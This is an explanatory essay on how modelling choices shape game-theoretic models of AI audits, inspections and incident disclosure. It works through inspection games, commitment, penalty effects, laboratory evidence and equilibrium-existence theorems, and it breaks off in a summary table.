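# How Modelling Choices Shape Game Models of AI Audits, Inspections and Incident Disclosure

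## What an audit game or a disclosure game specifies

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. An audit game models oversight. One party is required to follow a rule, another can check whether it does, and both complying and checking take effort or resources. In a disclosure game, one party knows something unwelcome and decides whether to tell others.

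Audit games go back to the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of arms-control inspections (Avenhaus, *Applications of Inspection Games*, 2004). *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) lists tax auditing, fare evasion and pollution among their other uses. Modellers have recently begun applying them to AI companies. To predict whether such a company will follow its safety rules or disclose an accident, a modeller has to make many choices before solving the game, and small changes to those choices can reverse the prediction.

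### Audits, inspections and incident reports

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe in detail what an AI audit would be. By frontier AI they mean general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best in existence. The auditor verifies whether particular safety and security claims by the developer are true, and evaluates the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards, which may be laws, industry practice or the developer's own policies. The auditor must be a third party with deep access to non-public information. It sets out its findings in an audit report, along with how much confidence they deserve.

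The paper proposes four assurance levels for that last purpose. An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks or months and looks mainly at one system, with limited inside information. At the highest level, the auditor monitors the whole company continuously and can detect active attempts to deceive it. Auditors at the two lower levels may well catch honest mistakes, but they are less likely to catch a developer that hides things on purpose, which is the kind of developer most audit games are about. Brundage and colleagues judge that the two upper levels are not yet feasible. They found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had no better access than an ordinary user, and that developers took part voluntarily. One of the few cases they count as an audit at even the lowest level is a review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of a report by the developer Anthropic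 on the risk of sabotage by its models.

In an inspection, an authority checks whether another party follows legal rules, but it lacks the resources to check everything. The checking party is called the inspector in the classical two-player models and usually the auditor in writing on AI.

In an incident report, the developer itself tells an authority or the public about an event in which its system did harm or came close. Aviation regulators have long required reports of accidents and major incidents. Whether or not the law requires a report, the developer is often the first to know about the event, and sometimes the only one who knows.

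### The parts of a game

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game by its players, the strategies available to each, and the payoffs. When the order of events matters, the modeller also specifies who moves when and what each player knows at that point.

Suppose a developer is about to release a model, and its own policy calls for a safety test first. The developer can run the test or skip it, and an auditor can examine the release or not. The payoffs below are invented, and each cell lists the developer's first and the auditor's second.

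| | Auditor audits | Auditor stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Developer runs the test | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Developer skips the test | −10, −1 | 0, −4 |

Running the test lowers the developer's payoff by 2, mostly through delay. If the developer skips the test and the auditor checks, the auditor finds out, and the penalty and the late test together lower the developer's payoff by 10. An audit lowers the auditor's payoff by 1. A skipped test that nobody discovers lowers it by 4, because the auditor cares about what an untested model might do.

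That paragraph specifies every part of the game, including several modelling decisions that are easy to miss. There are two players, so the game leaves out users, rival developers and the regulator. Each player has two actions, although a real developer could also run a shorter and worse test and call it the full one. The players choose simultaneously, which in game theory means only that neither sees the other's choice before making its own. The information structure specifies what each player knows when it acts. Here, both know the whole table, but neither knows what the other is doing. The payoffs represent how each player values the results, which can depend on more than money. Standard game theory does not compare payoffs between players, so the −10 and the −4 do not mean that the developer suffers more than the auditor.

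A disclosure game has the same parts, but the information structure matters most. Chance determines whether an incident happens. If one does, the developer learns of it and either reports it or stays silent. The regulator then decides whether to investigate, based on the report or the lack of one. The modeller must also specify what the regulator believes when it hears nothing, which the table did not require. Silence can come from a developer with a clean record or from one with a lot to hide, and how likely the regulator thinks each is affects whether a developer benefits from hiding an incident.

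The last ingredient is a solution concept, the rule that turns all this into a prediction.

### Best responses, equilibrium and commitment

A player's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. If the auditor audits, the developer's best response is to run the test, which gives it −2 rather than −10. If the auditor doesn't audit, the developer does better to skip the test. The auditor prefers to audit if the developer skips the test, and to save the cost of an audit if the developer runs it.

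A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. No cell of the table is an equilibrium, because in each one a player would gain by switching actions. That switch leads to a cell where the other player would gain by switching, and the cycle never ends. The game therefore has no equilibrium in pure strategies, which are strategies that pick a single action.

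The game does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, where each player picks among actions with fixed probabilities. Suppose the auditor audits with probability p. Testing costs the developer 2 for certain and skipping costs it 10p on average, so the developer is indifferent at p = 20%. Suppose also that the developer skips with probability s. Auditing costs the auditor 1 and not auditing costs it 4s on average, so the auditor is indifferent at s = 25%. At these probabilities, neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. The model therefore predicts that the auditor examines one release in five and the developer skips one test in four.

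That prediction leans heavily on the timing. Keep every payoff in the table and change only who sees what, and in what order:

| Timing and information | Auditor | Developer | Auditor's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sees the other's choice | Audits 20% of releases | Skips 25% of tests | −1 |
| Auditor announces its odds first and must keep to them | Audits 20% of releases | Never skips | −0.2 |
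| Developer sees whether the auditor is coming before it decides | Audits every release | Never skips | −1 |

The middle row shows commitment, where one player fixes and announces its policy before the others respond. Economists call this a leader-follower or Stackelberg game. The auditor audits exactly as often as in the simultaneous game, but the developer stops skipping. In the simultaneous game the developer had to skip sometimes, because otherwise the auditor would have had no reason to audit. An auditor that has committed to its policy audits even if the developer never skips. In the middle row the developer knows only the odds of an audit, so skipping is risky on every release. In the bottom row it learns the auditor's actual decision and can skip safely whenever there is no audit, so the auditor has to audit every time.

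The same effect appears in serious models such as von Stengel's, in which an inspector spreads a few inspections over a larger number of periods. When both sides choose simultaneously, the inspected party violates with some probability from the start, but when the inspector commits to the same random schedule, the inspected party acts legally as long as any inspections remain. The effect depends on a credible commitment, which an auditor may be unable to make if its budget can be cut next year.

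In the middle row, the developer is exactly indifferent at a 20% audit rate, so the claim that it never skips depends on a tie-breaking rule, an assumption about what a player does when two actions give it the same payoff. Avenhaus uses the same rule in a model of arms-control verification, where the inspected state complies when violating would serve it equally well.

### When there are several equilibria, or none

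The auditing example has one equilibrium, but many games have more. The standard example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a deer together or a hare alone. In an AI version, two rival developers each decide whether to delay a release for full testing. If both delay, each gets a payoff of 2. A developer that rushes gets 1 whatever the other does, and one that delays alone gets 0 because its customers leave. Both delaying is an equilibrium, and so is both rushing. Brundage and colleagues have a similar worry that if only some developers take part in audits, the responsible ones bear a burden that their rivals avoid.

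The payoffs do not determine which of the two equilibria the players will reach, so the modeller has to add an assumption about equilibrium selection. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when a game has two or more possible outcomes, the equilibrium concept no longer gives an obvious answer, and predicting one of them presupposes some process that leads all the players to expect the same one. For developers, that process might be a law, an industry agreement or habit, none of which is in the payoff table.

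A game can also have no equilibrium. If two players each name a number and the larger number wins a prize, there is no equilibrium, because the loser could always have named a larger number. Modellers want to rule this out before they start, since a model without an equilibrium yields no prediction under this solution concept. The statements policymakers care about, such as that a higher fine leads to more testing, usually compare the equilibrium before a change with the equilibrium after it. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies. If a developer can choose any level of testing effort on a continuous scale, Nash's theorem does not apply, and the modeller needs another theorem with its own conditions.

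### Why real parties may not play it

An existence theorem shows that a model has an equilibrium, but not how the parties would reach it. To play an equilibrium, each party has to know its own payoffs, correctly predict what the others will do, and respond well. Two parties who have dealt with each other for years may manage this, but a developer facing its first audit has no past audits to learn from.

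In a mixed equilibrium, a player also has no reason of its own to choose the equilibrium probabilities. In the example, the developer gets −2 on average whether it tests or skips, so it would do equally well skipping 5% or 60% of the time instead of 25%. The 25% is the rate that keeps the auditor indifferent. The figure can instead be read as a share of a large population, so that a quarter of developers skip. This reading works well enough for train passengers but badly for frontier AI, because there are only a few frontier developers.

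Ticket checks on Munich's public transport, which Avenhaus modelled, provide a small test. In his equilibrium, the chance of a check equals the fare divided by the fine, and just enough passengers travel without a ticket for the fines to cover the cost of checking. The Munich figures roughly fitted the first condition but were far from the second, since the city treasurer had complained in 1997 that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests that the checks were not really random, because habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time, and that the inspectors took too little account of differences in how often and at what hours passengers travelled. His first suggestion implies that the model had the wrong information structure for some passengers, who belonged in the bottom row of the table above rather than the top. One match out of two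 in a single city is thin evidence either way, but the model missed on the behaviour of the people under inspection, which is what a regulator most wants to predict correctly.

### Three reasons for a simplification

Every model leaves things out. Asking why a model makes a particular simplification is more useful than complaining about simplification in general, because the reason affects what goes wrong if the simplification is false. This question arises in all the cases in the following sections, and three answers recur.

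A simplification may be close enough to the truth to do little harm. The basic Munich model leaves out passengers who own a monthly ticket but have forgotten it at home. Such passengers exist, but Avenhaus reports that including them does not change the results significantly.

An unrealistic assumption may make a game's algebra manageable. Von Stengel solves his game one period at a time, a method that assumes the inspector learns after every period whether a violation took place, even when it did not inspect. He rightly calls this assumption questionable in practice. He then proves that the inspector's optimal probability of inspecting does not depend on how many violations have already succeeded, so the solution also holds for an inspector that knows nothing about them. Few false assumptions come with a proof that they are harmless. Without one, it is sensible to drop the assumption, solve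 the more complicated game by computer and check whether the answer changes.

An assumption may also be included to guarantee that a model has an equilibrium. The tie-breaking rule in the commitment example does this. At an announced audit rate of 20%, the developer is indifferent between testing and skipping, and the rule is that it tests. If it skipped instead, the auditor would have to announce a rate above 20%. A rate of 21% would work, but 20.1% would also work and cost the auditor less. Because a lower rate above 20% is always available, there would be no best rate to announce and hence no equilibrium. The tie-breaking rule is harmless here, since a real auditor could announce 21% and lose almost nothing. In other models, the assumption that secures an equilibrium also removes something that matters for safety, such as a penalty that jumps when a developer crosses a legal threshold.

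The same assumption can be made for different reasons in different settings. The example assumes that an audit always finds a skipped test. That might be roughly true at the highest assurance level. At the lowest, where an auditor gets only a few weeks of limited access, the assumption is mainly a convenience, and it greatly affects the result. The detection probability is the chance that an audit, if it takes place, finds a violation that exists. If this probability falls to one half, the auditor has to announce an audit rate of 40% to deter the developer from skipping the test. If it falls below one in five, even auditing every release is not enough.

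## One developer and one inspector

The auditor and developer in the example above were playing a small version of the inspection game, the oldest model in this field. Melvin Dresher's version from the early 1960s, which von Stengel later generalised, has many periods. With one period, one inspector and one developer, the game fits in a four-cell payoff table and takes two lines of algebra to solve.

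### The game and its solution

The developer gets 0 for complying, b for a violation that nobody detects and −f for one that the inspector detects. An inspection costs the inspector c. A violation does harm h, and an inspection that finds it averts s of that harm. We assume for now that every inspection of a violating developer finds the violation. Each cell lists the developer's payoff first.

| | Inspector inspects | Inspector stays away |
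|---|---|---|
| Developer complies | 0, −c | 0, 0 |
| Developer violates | −f, −c − h + s | b, −h |

If the inspector inspects with probability p, violating gives the developer b(1 − p) − fp on average, which equals the 0 from complying when p = b/(b + f). If the developer violates with probability v, an inspection costs c and has probability v of averting a loss of s, so the inspector is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when v = c/s. When b, f and c are positive and s is larger than c, these two probabilities form the only equilibrium.

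With b = 10, f = 40, c = 1 and h = s = 20, the inspector inspects 10/50 = 20% of the time and the developer violates 1/20 = 5% of the time. The inspector loses 1 on average whether or not it inspects. If it inspects, it loses 1 on the inspection but averts all the harm, and if it doesn't, it has a 5% chance of losing 20.

In these formulas, the developer's gain and penalty determine how often the inspector inspects, while the inspector's cost and benefit determine how often the developer violates. Each player's probability has to keep the other player indifferent, so it depends on the other player's payoffs. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls this the strategic incentive effect. The probability of a violation depends on s, the part of the harm that an inspection can still prevent, and the harm h itself appears in neither formula. If the inspector arrives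 after a release, when half the harm has already happened, s falls to 10 and the developer violates 10% of the time.

### Why a higher penalty may not deter

If the penalty f rises from 40 to 90 and nothing else changes, the inspection rate falls to 10/100 = 10% and the violation rate stays at 5%. The inspector still loses 1 on average, but inspections account for 0.1 of that loss instead of 0.2. In this model, the tougher penalty slightly increases unaverted harm, from 0.8 to 0.9, because fewer violations are inspected.

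The political scientist George Tsebelis made this result famous in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (1989). The paper compares the decision to go out without an umbrella when it may rain with the decision to speed when the police may be out. Unlike the chance of rain, the chance of a patrol depends on what people decide. Someone who treats a rational opponent like the weather commits what Tsebelis calls the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who believed he was alone on his island. Tsebelis finds this fallacy in the economic theory of crime that goes back to Gary Becker, in which an offender weighs the gain against a given chance of punishment. If that chance were fixed, a higher fine would reduce speeding. In Tsebelis's account, drivers slow down at first when the fine rises, but the police then have less to do and patrol less, and drivers speed up again until violations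 return to their old rate.

He draws the same conclusion for regulated industries, where fines do not change firms' behaviour at equilibrium. Rewarding compliance, like fining violations, only reduces enforcement. To reduce violations, a legislator has to change the enforcing agency's payoffs. In the numerical example, halving the cost of an inspection halves the violation rate to 2.5%. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar tension between two AI models, in which stronger penalties deter the model that solves a problem but also weaken the incentive of the model that checks the solution.

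Tsebelis defends the result against the objection that it needs perfectly rational drivers. He obtains the same equilibrium when each side is almost certain of the other's payoffs, and when people switch to whatever has been working better. *Penalty and Crime* (Tsebelis 1993) reports the same result for a model in which neither side fully knows the other's payoffs and for one with more than two strategies. In the 1989 article, though, his theorem for larger games allows the offender to respond to a changed penalty either by keeping the same mixture of actions or by changing which actions it mixes. A developer that can cut corners in several ways may therefore give up one of them when the penalty for it rises, which is often what the legislator wanted.

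The replies to Tsebelis mostly concern the inspector. Tullock (1995), in *Further Comments on Penalty and Crime*, objects that the police work under supervision and cannot cut enforcement whenever it suits them. If the inspection rate stays at 20% after the fine goes up, a developer that was previously indifferent now strictly prefers to comply, so the higher fine deters violations, as Becker concluded.

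*Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) calls the penalty result misleading because the two sides' payoffs are not independent, above all in tax evasion. In the inspection game, if the inspector collects the penalty, finding a violation is worth s + f to the inspector instead of s, and the violation rate becomes c/(s + f). Raising f from 40 to 90 then reduces violations from about 1.7% to 0.9%. Avenhaus's model of the Munich ticket checks has this form, since the fines pay for the checks. Whether a higher fine deters violations may therefore depend on who receives the money, which a modeller could easily treat as a minor detail.

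*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) describes another reply, from the political scientist William Bianco. If the same two parties keep meeting, they can settle into a deal that benefits both, in which one complies and the other does not inspect. A higher penalty makes the deal easier to sustain, so it can reduce violations after all. Rauhut and Junker agree with Tsebelis that such deals are plausible only in small towns with few police officers and few inhabitants. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers and not many more auditors, so such deals seem plausible there too.

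The model also assumes that the inspector can inspect as often as the equilibrium requires. Suppose the inspector has the staff to inspect only 15% of releases. With f = 40, deterrence requires inspecting 20%, so the developer always violates and the inspector inspects as much as it can. With f = 90, inspecting 10% is enough, and the game returns to its mixed equilibrium, with violations at 5%. Raising the penalty from 40 to 90 therefore cuts violations from 100% to 5%. Tsebelis's result applies to an inspector that could inspect more often but chooses not to. This is probably the most important qualification for AI, where auditors with the necessary skills and access are scarce.

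### What the probabilities mean

The economist John Harsanyi's purification theorem, published in 1973, offers a better way to interpret a developer's seemingly random choice about whether to break its own rules. Each player knows something about its own payoffs that the other doesn't, and takes the action that is best given that knowledge. The choice looks random only to the other player, who lacks the knowledge.

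Suppose the developer's gain from a violation in the inspection game varies from release to release, and is larger when a deadline is tight. It is equally likely to fall anywhere between 8 and 12, and only the developer knows it. The inspector's cost depends on how busy its staff are. It is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, and only the inspector knows it. In equilibrium, the developer violates if its gain exceeds about 11.85, and the inspector inspects if its cost is below about 0.73. Neither randomises, but an observer who can't see the gain or the cost would see the developer violate 3.6% of the time and the inspector inspect 22.9% of the time. As the private variation shrinks, these rates approach the 5% and 20% of the original game.

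| Private variation | Inspection and violation rates at f = 40 | Inspection and violation rates at f = 90 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20%, 5% | 10%, 5% |
| Small (b from 9.8 to 10.2, c from 0.95 to 1.05) | 20.3%, 4.9% | 10.2%, 4.8% |
| Large (b from 8 to 12, c from 0.5 to 1.5) | 22.9%, 3.6% | 11.7%, 3.1% |

On this reading, the higher penalty does reduce violations when private variation is large, from 3.6% to 3.1% (last column). An inspector that needs to inspect less often can inspect only on the days when inspecting costs it least, and a cheap inspection is worthwhile even if violations are rare. The effect is small, so Tsebelis's claim still holds approximately. It holds exactly if the developer knows the inspector's cost, even when the developer's own gain is private.

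Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that the two players' private circumstances are unrelated. This assumption is doubtful when several developers rush to release at once, because their gains from skipping a test rise just as the inspector's staff become busiest. A developer that knows this can infer from its own deadline that an inspection is unlikely.

### Announcing the inspection rate

Suppose the inspector can now commit to an announced inspection rate while keeping secret which releases it will inspect. At any rate above 20%, the developer's best response is to comply, so the inspector loses only the cost of its inspections. At a rate just above 20%, that is about 0.2 per release, compared with a loss of 1 without commitment. At a rate q below 20%, the developer always violates and the inspector loses 20 − 19q per release, because each inspection costs 1 and averts a loss of 20.

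| Announced rate | Developer's response | Inspector's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Violates | 18.1 |
| 20%, ties go in the inspector's favour | Complies | 0.2 |
| 20%, ties go against the inspector | Violates | 16.2 |
| 20.1% | Complies | 0.201 |
| 21% | Complies | 0.21 |

As in the earlier example, the inspector has a best inspection rate only if the developer complies when indifferent. If the developer violates when indifferent, the inspector's loss is 16.2 at a rate of exactly 20%, but the inspector can bring the loss as close to 0.2 as it likes by inspecting slightly more often.

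In practice, an exact tie matters less than the sharp drop in the inspector's payoff just below the threshold. Suppose the inspector has misjudged the developer's gain, and b is 12 rather than 10. The threshold is then 12/52, or about 23%. An inspector that announced 21% faces a developer that always violates, and loses about 16. Announcing 25% would have increased spending on inspections by only 0.04 and deterred any developer with a gain below 13.3. Since the inspector loses hundreds of times more by falling short than by overshooting, it should leave a margin that reflects how little it knows about b. The textbook model's exact optimum, with ties in the inspector's favour, is a bad recommendation because it leaves no margin.

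The benefit of a higher penalty is clearer here than in the simultaneous game. Raising the penalty f to 90 halves the inspection rate needed for deterrence, which cuts the inspector's loss from about 0.2 to about 0.1. There are no violations at either penalty, so the benefit comes entirely from inspecting less often.

Commitment has long been part of the theory. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls it leadership and describes it as a concept that applies naturally to inspections. There is some casual evidence for it, but that evidence does not distinguish a commitment model from a simultaneous game. According to the book chapter *Inspector Leadership*, parties under inspection behave legally in the vast majority of cases, but a simultaneous game with a 5% violation rate predicts the same.

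The inspector has a reason to inspect less often than it announced, because once the developer complies, every inspection is money wasted. Tsebelis argues that his equilibrium survives even if the police choose their patrol rate first, a case he calls Stackelberg. In his argument, however, the police reduce their patrols as soon as the public obeys, so they have not committed to that rate. The supervision that Tullock pointed to could make an announced rate believable. So could a law that fixes the number of audits, or a budget that the inspector can spend on nothing else.

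Even an honest inspector might struggle to prove that it inspects as often as it promised. If it inspects each release with a probability of 21%, there is a 9% chance that ten releases in a row go without an inspection. A developer that has seen ten such releases cannot tell whether this happened by chance or the inspector broke its promise, and frontier developers do not make hundreds of major releases from which to estimate the true rate.

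### Inspections that miss violations

Let d be the probability that an inspection detects a violation, and let an undetected violation give the developer b as before. With an inspection rate of q, violating gives the developer b − qd(b + f) on average. Deterrence requires qd to exceed b/(b + f), which is still 20%, so the limits on the announced rate are the same as in the earlier example.

| Detection probability | Announced rate must exceed | Violation rate if the inspector cannot commit |
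|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 5% |
| 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 25% | 80% | 20% |
| Below 20% | No rate is enough | 100% |

Poor detection has a second drawback for an inspector that cannot commit. An inspection that finds only half the violations averts, on average, half as much harm as one that finds them all, so violations have to be twice as common before inspecting is worthwhile.

A severe penalty can compensate for weak detection. At d = 10% and f = 40, even inspecting every release does not deter the developer. At f = 140, the threshold falls to 10/150, or 6.7%, and an announced inspection rate just above two releases in three is enough. As with the understaffed inspector, the rule that penalties do not affect violations fails here because no feasible amount of inspection deters the developer at the lower penalty.

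Inspectors can also raise false alarms, which weaken deterrence because they punish compliance. If an inspection catches half of all violations but wrongly penalises a complying developer one time in ten, the inspection rate needed for deterrence rises from 40% to about 48%. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) studies inspections that unfold over time and can raise false alarms. The inspector announces its procedures in advance, and the inspected party then complies under assumptions that Avenhaus and Okada consider reasonable. The hard part for an AI auditor is measuring d, because missed violations usually leave no record from which to calculate the miss rate.

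### Laboratory tests of the penalty claim

Field data have not settled whether penalties deter. Tsebelis cites a 1978 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, who found the evidence too weak to confirm a deterrent effect, and counts this as indirect support for his theory. This reads too much into the review, since a real effect that is hard to measure would produce the same finding. Rauhut and Junker note that later field studies have had mixed results. They therefore ran a laboratory experiment at the University of Leipzig, where they could set the penalty themselves.

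The 196 subjects first earned money in a quiz and then played 30 rounds in groups of four, reshuffled each round. Two members of each group could steal from each other, and each of them had an inspector who could pay to check whether they had stolen. Stealing brought the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. An inspection cost 5 points and brought the inspector 10 if it uncovered a theft. The penalty was 6 points for 15 rounds and 25 points for the other 15. It went up in the first experiment and down in the second, which separates the effect of the penalty from that of practice. The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the round-by-round averages.

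| | Low penalty | High penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Theft, predicted | 50% | 50% |
| Theft, first experiment | 54–66% | 33–46% |
| Theft, second experiment | 64–72% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, predicted | 83% | 20% |
| Inspection, first experiment | 48–56% | 31–40% |
| Inspection, second experiment | 54–64% | 42–56% |

The theory predicted that a higher penalty would not change the rate of theft, but theft fell by roughly 20 percentage points in both experiments. Inspections fell when the penalty rose, as Tsebelis said they would, but by about 10 to 17 points instead of the predicted 63. This was far too little to cancel the penalty's effect on theft.

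Rauhut and Junker explain this by limits on strategic reasoning, which they tested with simulated players who learn from experience. When these players respond perfectly to the averages they have seen, theft and inspection swing around the equilibrium rates, and a higher penalty has no effect on theft. When each decision is about half calculation and half random noise, the simulated rates resemble the human ones. They conclude that punishment works because people are imperfectly rational. The experimental result is better supported than this explanation, because the simulation results depend on the kind of noise, as the researchers acknowledge, and they chose one that pulls all behaviour towards 50%.

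The experiment's 15 rounds may cover only the short run, in which Tsebelis also expects a higher penalty to reduce violations. But the short run may be what matters for AI, since a frontier developer may not go through even 15 audits under the same rules. A more serious worry is that the subjects were individuals playing for small sums. A company with a legal department might calculate better than they did, which would bring its behaviour closer to the theory and make penalties less effective.

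*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) compared fines for misbehaviour with bonuses for good behaviour. More than 100 volunteers played employers, who could inspect, and workers, who could supply high or low effort, according to the Nottingham School of Economics research briefing *Bankers, beware*. In some versions a worker caught shirking paid a fine, and in others a worker found working hard received a bonus. Compared with a version that had neither, fines almost halved shirking, while bonuses slightly increased it. The joint earnings of employers and workers were almost 19% higher with fines than with bonuses, although workers earned less with fines than with no incentives.

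Standard theory predicted that fines would deter in this experiment and that bonuses would backfire, so the result is weaker evidence against Tsebelis than it appears. An employer that has to pay a bonus whenever it finds a hard worker has less reason to inspect, and employers did inspect less. Fines deter in theory when the employer collects them, as in the example where the inspector keeps the penalty. The experiment is therefore good evidence about incentives that link the two sides' payoffs, but weak evidence about a fine that goes to the treasury. The result for bonuses is relevant to a regulator thinking of rewarding AI developers for clean audits, at least if the reward would come out of the auditor's own budget.

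### From one audited party to many

In all the games so far, someone other than the inspector has set the penalty. Jeremiah Blocki and co-authors published audit games in 2013 and 2015 in which the auditor faces a single audited party and commits to a punishment as well as to its inspections. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) describe these games as closely related to their own model, which has many audited parties.

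If the auditor chooses the penalty, the modeller must specify how much a harsher penalty costs the auditor. If it costs nothing, the auditor should threaten a very large penalty and rarely inspect, because the inspection probability, b/(b + f), approaches zero as f grows. Suppose each unit of f costs the auditor 0.001, perhaps because developers who fear ruin share less information. In the numerical example, the best penalty is then 90, with a total cost of 0.19 per release. A penalty of 40 raises the total to 0.24 because it requires more inspections, and a penalty of 140 raises it to about 0.21 because the harsher penalty costs more than it saves on inspections.

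Das and colleagues keep the penalty fixed and study many applicants, each of whom reports a type that determines a payment. Their motivating case is a US welfare programme that pays only people with few assets. A developer that classifies its own model as low-risk to escape heavier obligations is in much the same position. The auditor commits to an audit rate for each reported type. Unusually, they assume that if the announced policy allows several equilibria, the audited parties play the one that is worst for the auditor. Much of the earlier work looked for policies under which telling the truth is an equilibrium, without asking whether lying might be one too.

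The simplest example from Das and colleagues has two types in equal numbers. Low types are entitled to 1 and high types to 2, and a low type caught claiming to be high loses 4. If the auditor checks a share p of the high claims, lying gives a low type 2 − 4p, so it is indifferent between lying and telling the truth at p = 25%. Slightly above that rate, everyone tells the truth and the auditor's payoff per applicant is close to 1.875. At exactly 25%, every low type lies in the worst equilibrium, and the payoff is 0.25. The inspection game has the same sudden drop at 20%. Das and colleagues prove that an exact best policy can fail to exist, and they give a fast algorithm that comes as close to the best achievable payoff as the auditor wants. The algorithm sets the audit rates so that all the tempting lies are almost equally attractive, then adjusts the rates slightly so that nobody is indifferent.

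Under this assumption, the auditor never sets an audit rate exactly at a threshold. The extra audits this requires cost almost nothing as long as penalties do not grow faster, in proportion, than the payments people lie to get. Das and colleagues show that, under that condition, the best result the auditor can guarantee against hostile applicants equals the best result it can get with cooperative ones. They also find that a higher penalty never hurts an auditor that chooses its policy well, because the auditor can reduce its audit rates in proportion, which saves on audits and leaves the expected penalty for a lie unchanged.

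When the auditor has a fixed number of audits, planning for the worst equilibrium requires a larger budget. Suppose there are 100 applicants, as in the same example, and a budget of 20 audits. If all the low types are honest, there are 50 high claims, the auditor can check 40% of them, and a low type does better by being honest. If all the low types lie, there are 100 high claims, the auditor can check only 20%, and a low type does better by lying. Both situations are equilibria. An auditor that expects the honest one needs only about 13 audits to support it. An auditor that plans for the worst needs more than 25, enough to deter each applicant even if all the others lie. With a suitable policy, it will carry out only about half of them and keep the rest in reserve to deter mass lying. The pessimistic assumption is plausible here, since each low type gets 1.2 when they all lie and 1 when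 they are all honest.

Das and colleagues treat the audited parties as a continuum, so no single report changes the overall pattern of reports. This simplification fits welfare applicants much better than frontier developers. It matters most for policies that respond to the pattern, for example by auditing heavily when suspiciously many claims are favourable. With five developers, a single false claim shifts the share of favourable claims by 20 percentage points. Each developer would have to consider how its own report changes the auditor's response, and the results for these policies would need a new proof.

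## Auditing data deletion, and what a proof of equilibrium requires

Nash's theorem covers the inspection game, where each player has two actions, but not models where the developer chooses how thoroughly to test, or the auditor chooses how many checks to run, on a continuous scale. Those models need other theorems, each of which excludes some kinds of audit.

### What the theorems require

Let x be a player's action, y the actions of everyone else, and u(x, y) the player's payoff. At a Nash equilibrium, u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y) for every player and every alternative action x′.

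Gérard Debreu, Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg each published work in 1952 that led to the main theorem for continuous actions. As *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) states it, a pure-strategy equilibrium exists if every player's set of actions is compact and convex and every payoff is continuous and quasi-concave in the player's own action. On a line, a compact convex set is an interval that includes its endpoints, such as all effort levels from 0 to 1. A payoff is continuous if small changes in anyone's action change it only slightly. A player's payoff u(x, y) depends on the player's own action x and the other players' actions y, and it is quasi-concave in x if, for every y and every number r, the actions x with u(x, y) ≥ r form a convex set. In one dimension, such a payoff has a single peak or plateau.

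If a developer can go bankrupt, its payoff may have two peaks. Suppose a violation of size v, between 0 and 5, earns the developer 2v and incurs a fine of v², but the developer can pay only 9. Its payoff is 1 at v = 1, falls to −3 at v = 3, where the fine reaches 9, and rises back to 1 at v = 5. The developer's best responses are therefore a small violation and the largest possible one, and a slight change in the auditor's behaviour can make it switch from one to the other.

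Mixed strategies fill such gaps. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Quantum Information* (2007) notes that the theorem for convex sets does not apply to a finite set of actions, which is not convex. The probabilities of choosing those actions form a convex set, and average payoffs are linear in them, so Nash's theorem follows. Glicksberg extended this to infinitely many actions. A mixed equilibrium exists if the action sets are compact and the payoffs are continuous, even if the payoffs have several peaks.

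Glicksberg's version still does not cover any audit with a pass mark, because the payoff jumps at the mark. *All Games Have Equilibria* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026) describes two games that show why compactness and continuity matter. In Abraham Wald's 1945 game, the player who picks the larger number wins, and there is no equilibrium because the action set has no upper end. In a 1957 game by Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe, each player picks a number from 0 to 1, but the payoff jumps in places. One player can guarantee itself an average payoff of at most 1/3, but the other has no strategy that is sure to keep that average below 3/7, so no pair of mixed strategies is an equilibrium.

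Later theorems allow some jumps in payoffs. Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin (1986) proved that a mixed equilibrium exists under three conditions. First, payoffs may jump only on a thin set of action combinations, such as ties. Second, the sum of the players' payoffs at a jump must be at least as high as it is nearby. Third, a player at a jump must be able to do about as well by moving slightly to one side. Khan and colleagues point out that Dasgupta and Maskin had to exclude payoffs that jump up at a dominant action, one that is best whatever the others do. The fixed cost of starting a safety programme can cause such a jump. If the cost exceeds the benefit, the developer does best to make no effort. But Dasgupta and Maskin's proof approximates the game by finer and finer grids of actions. On a grid that leaves out zero effort, the developer has to pay the fixed cost and may then choose a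 substantial effort.

Philip Reny's 1999 theorem requires a condition called better-reply security. Roughly, whenever the players are not at an equilibrium, at least one of them has an action that does strictly better and keeps doing better if the others change their actions slightly. Two simpler conditions together imply it. Payoff security means each player can protect nearly all of its payoff against small changes by the others. Reciprocal upper semicontinuity means that if one player's payoff drops at a jump, another's rises. *The Moroccan Public Procurement Game* (2025) uses these conditions for a tender in which a bidder's payoff can fall from 1 to 0 when its bid rises slightly, but the bidder can protect itself by bidding a little less. For a pure equilibrium, Reny's theorem also requires single-peaked payoffs. For a mixed equilibrium, the security conditions must also hold for mixed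 strategies, and *Efficiency and Equilibria in Games of Optimal Derivative Design* (2011) notes that payoff security does not automatically carry over to them.

| Theorem | Main conditions | Equilibrium | Audit feature that strains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Finitely many players and actions | Mixed | Testing effort on a continuous scale |
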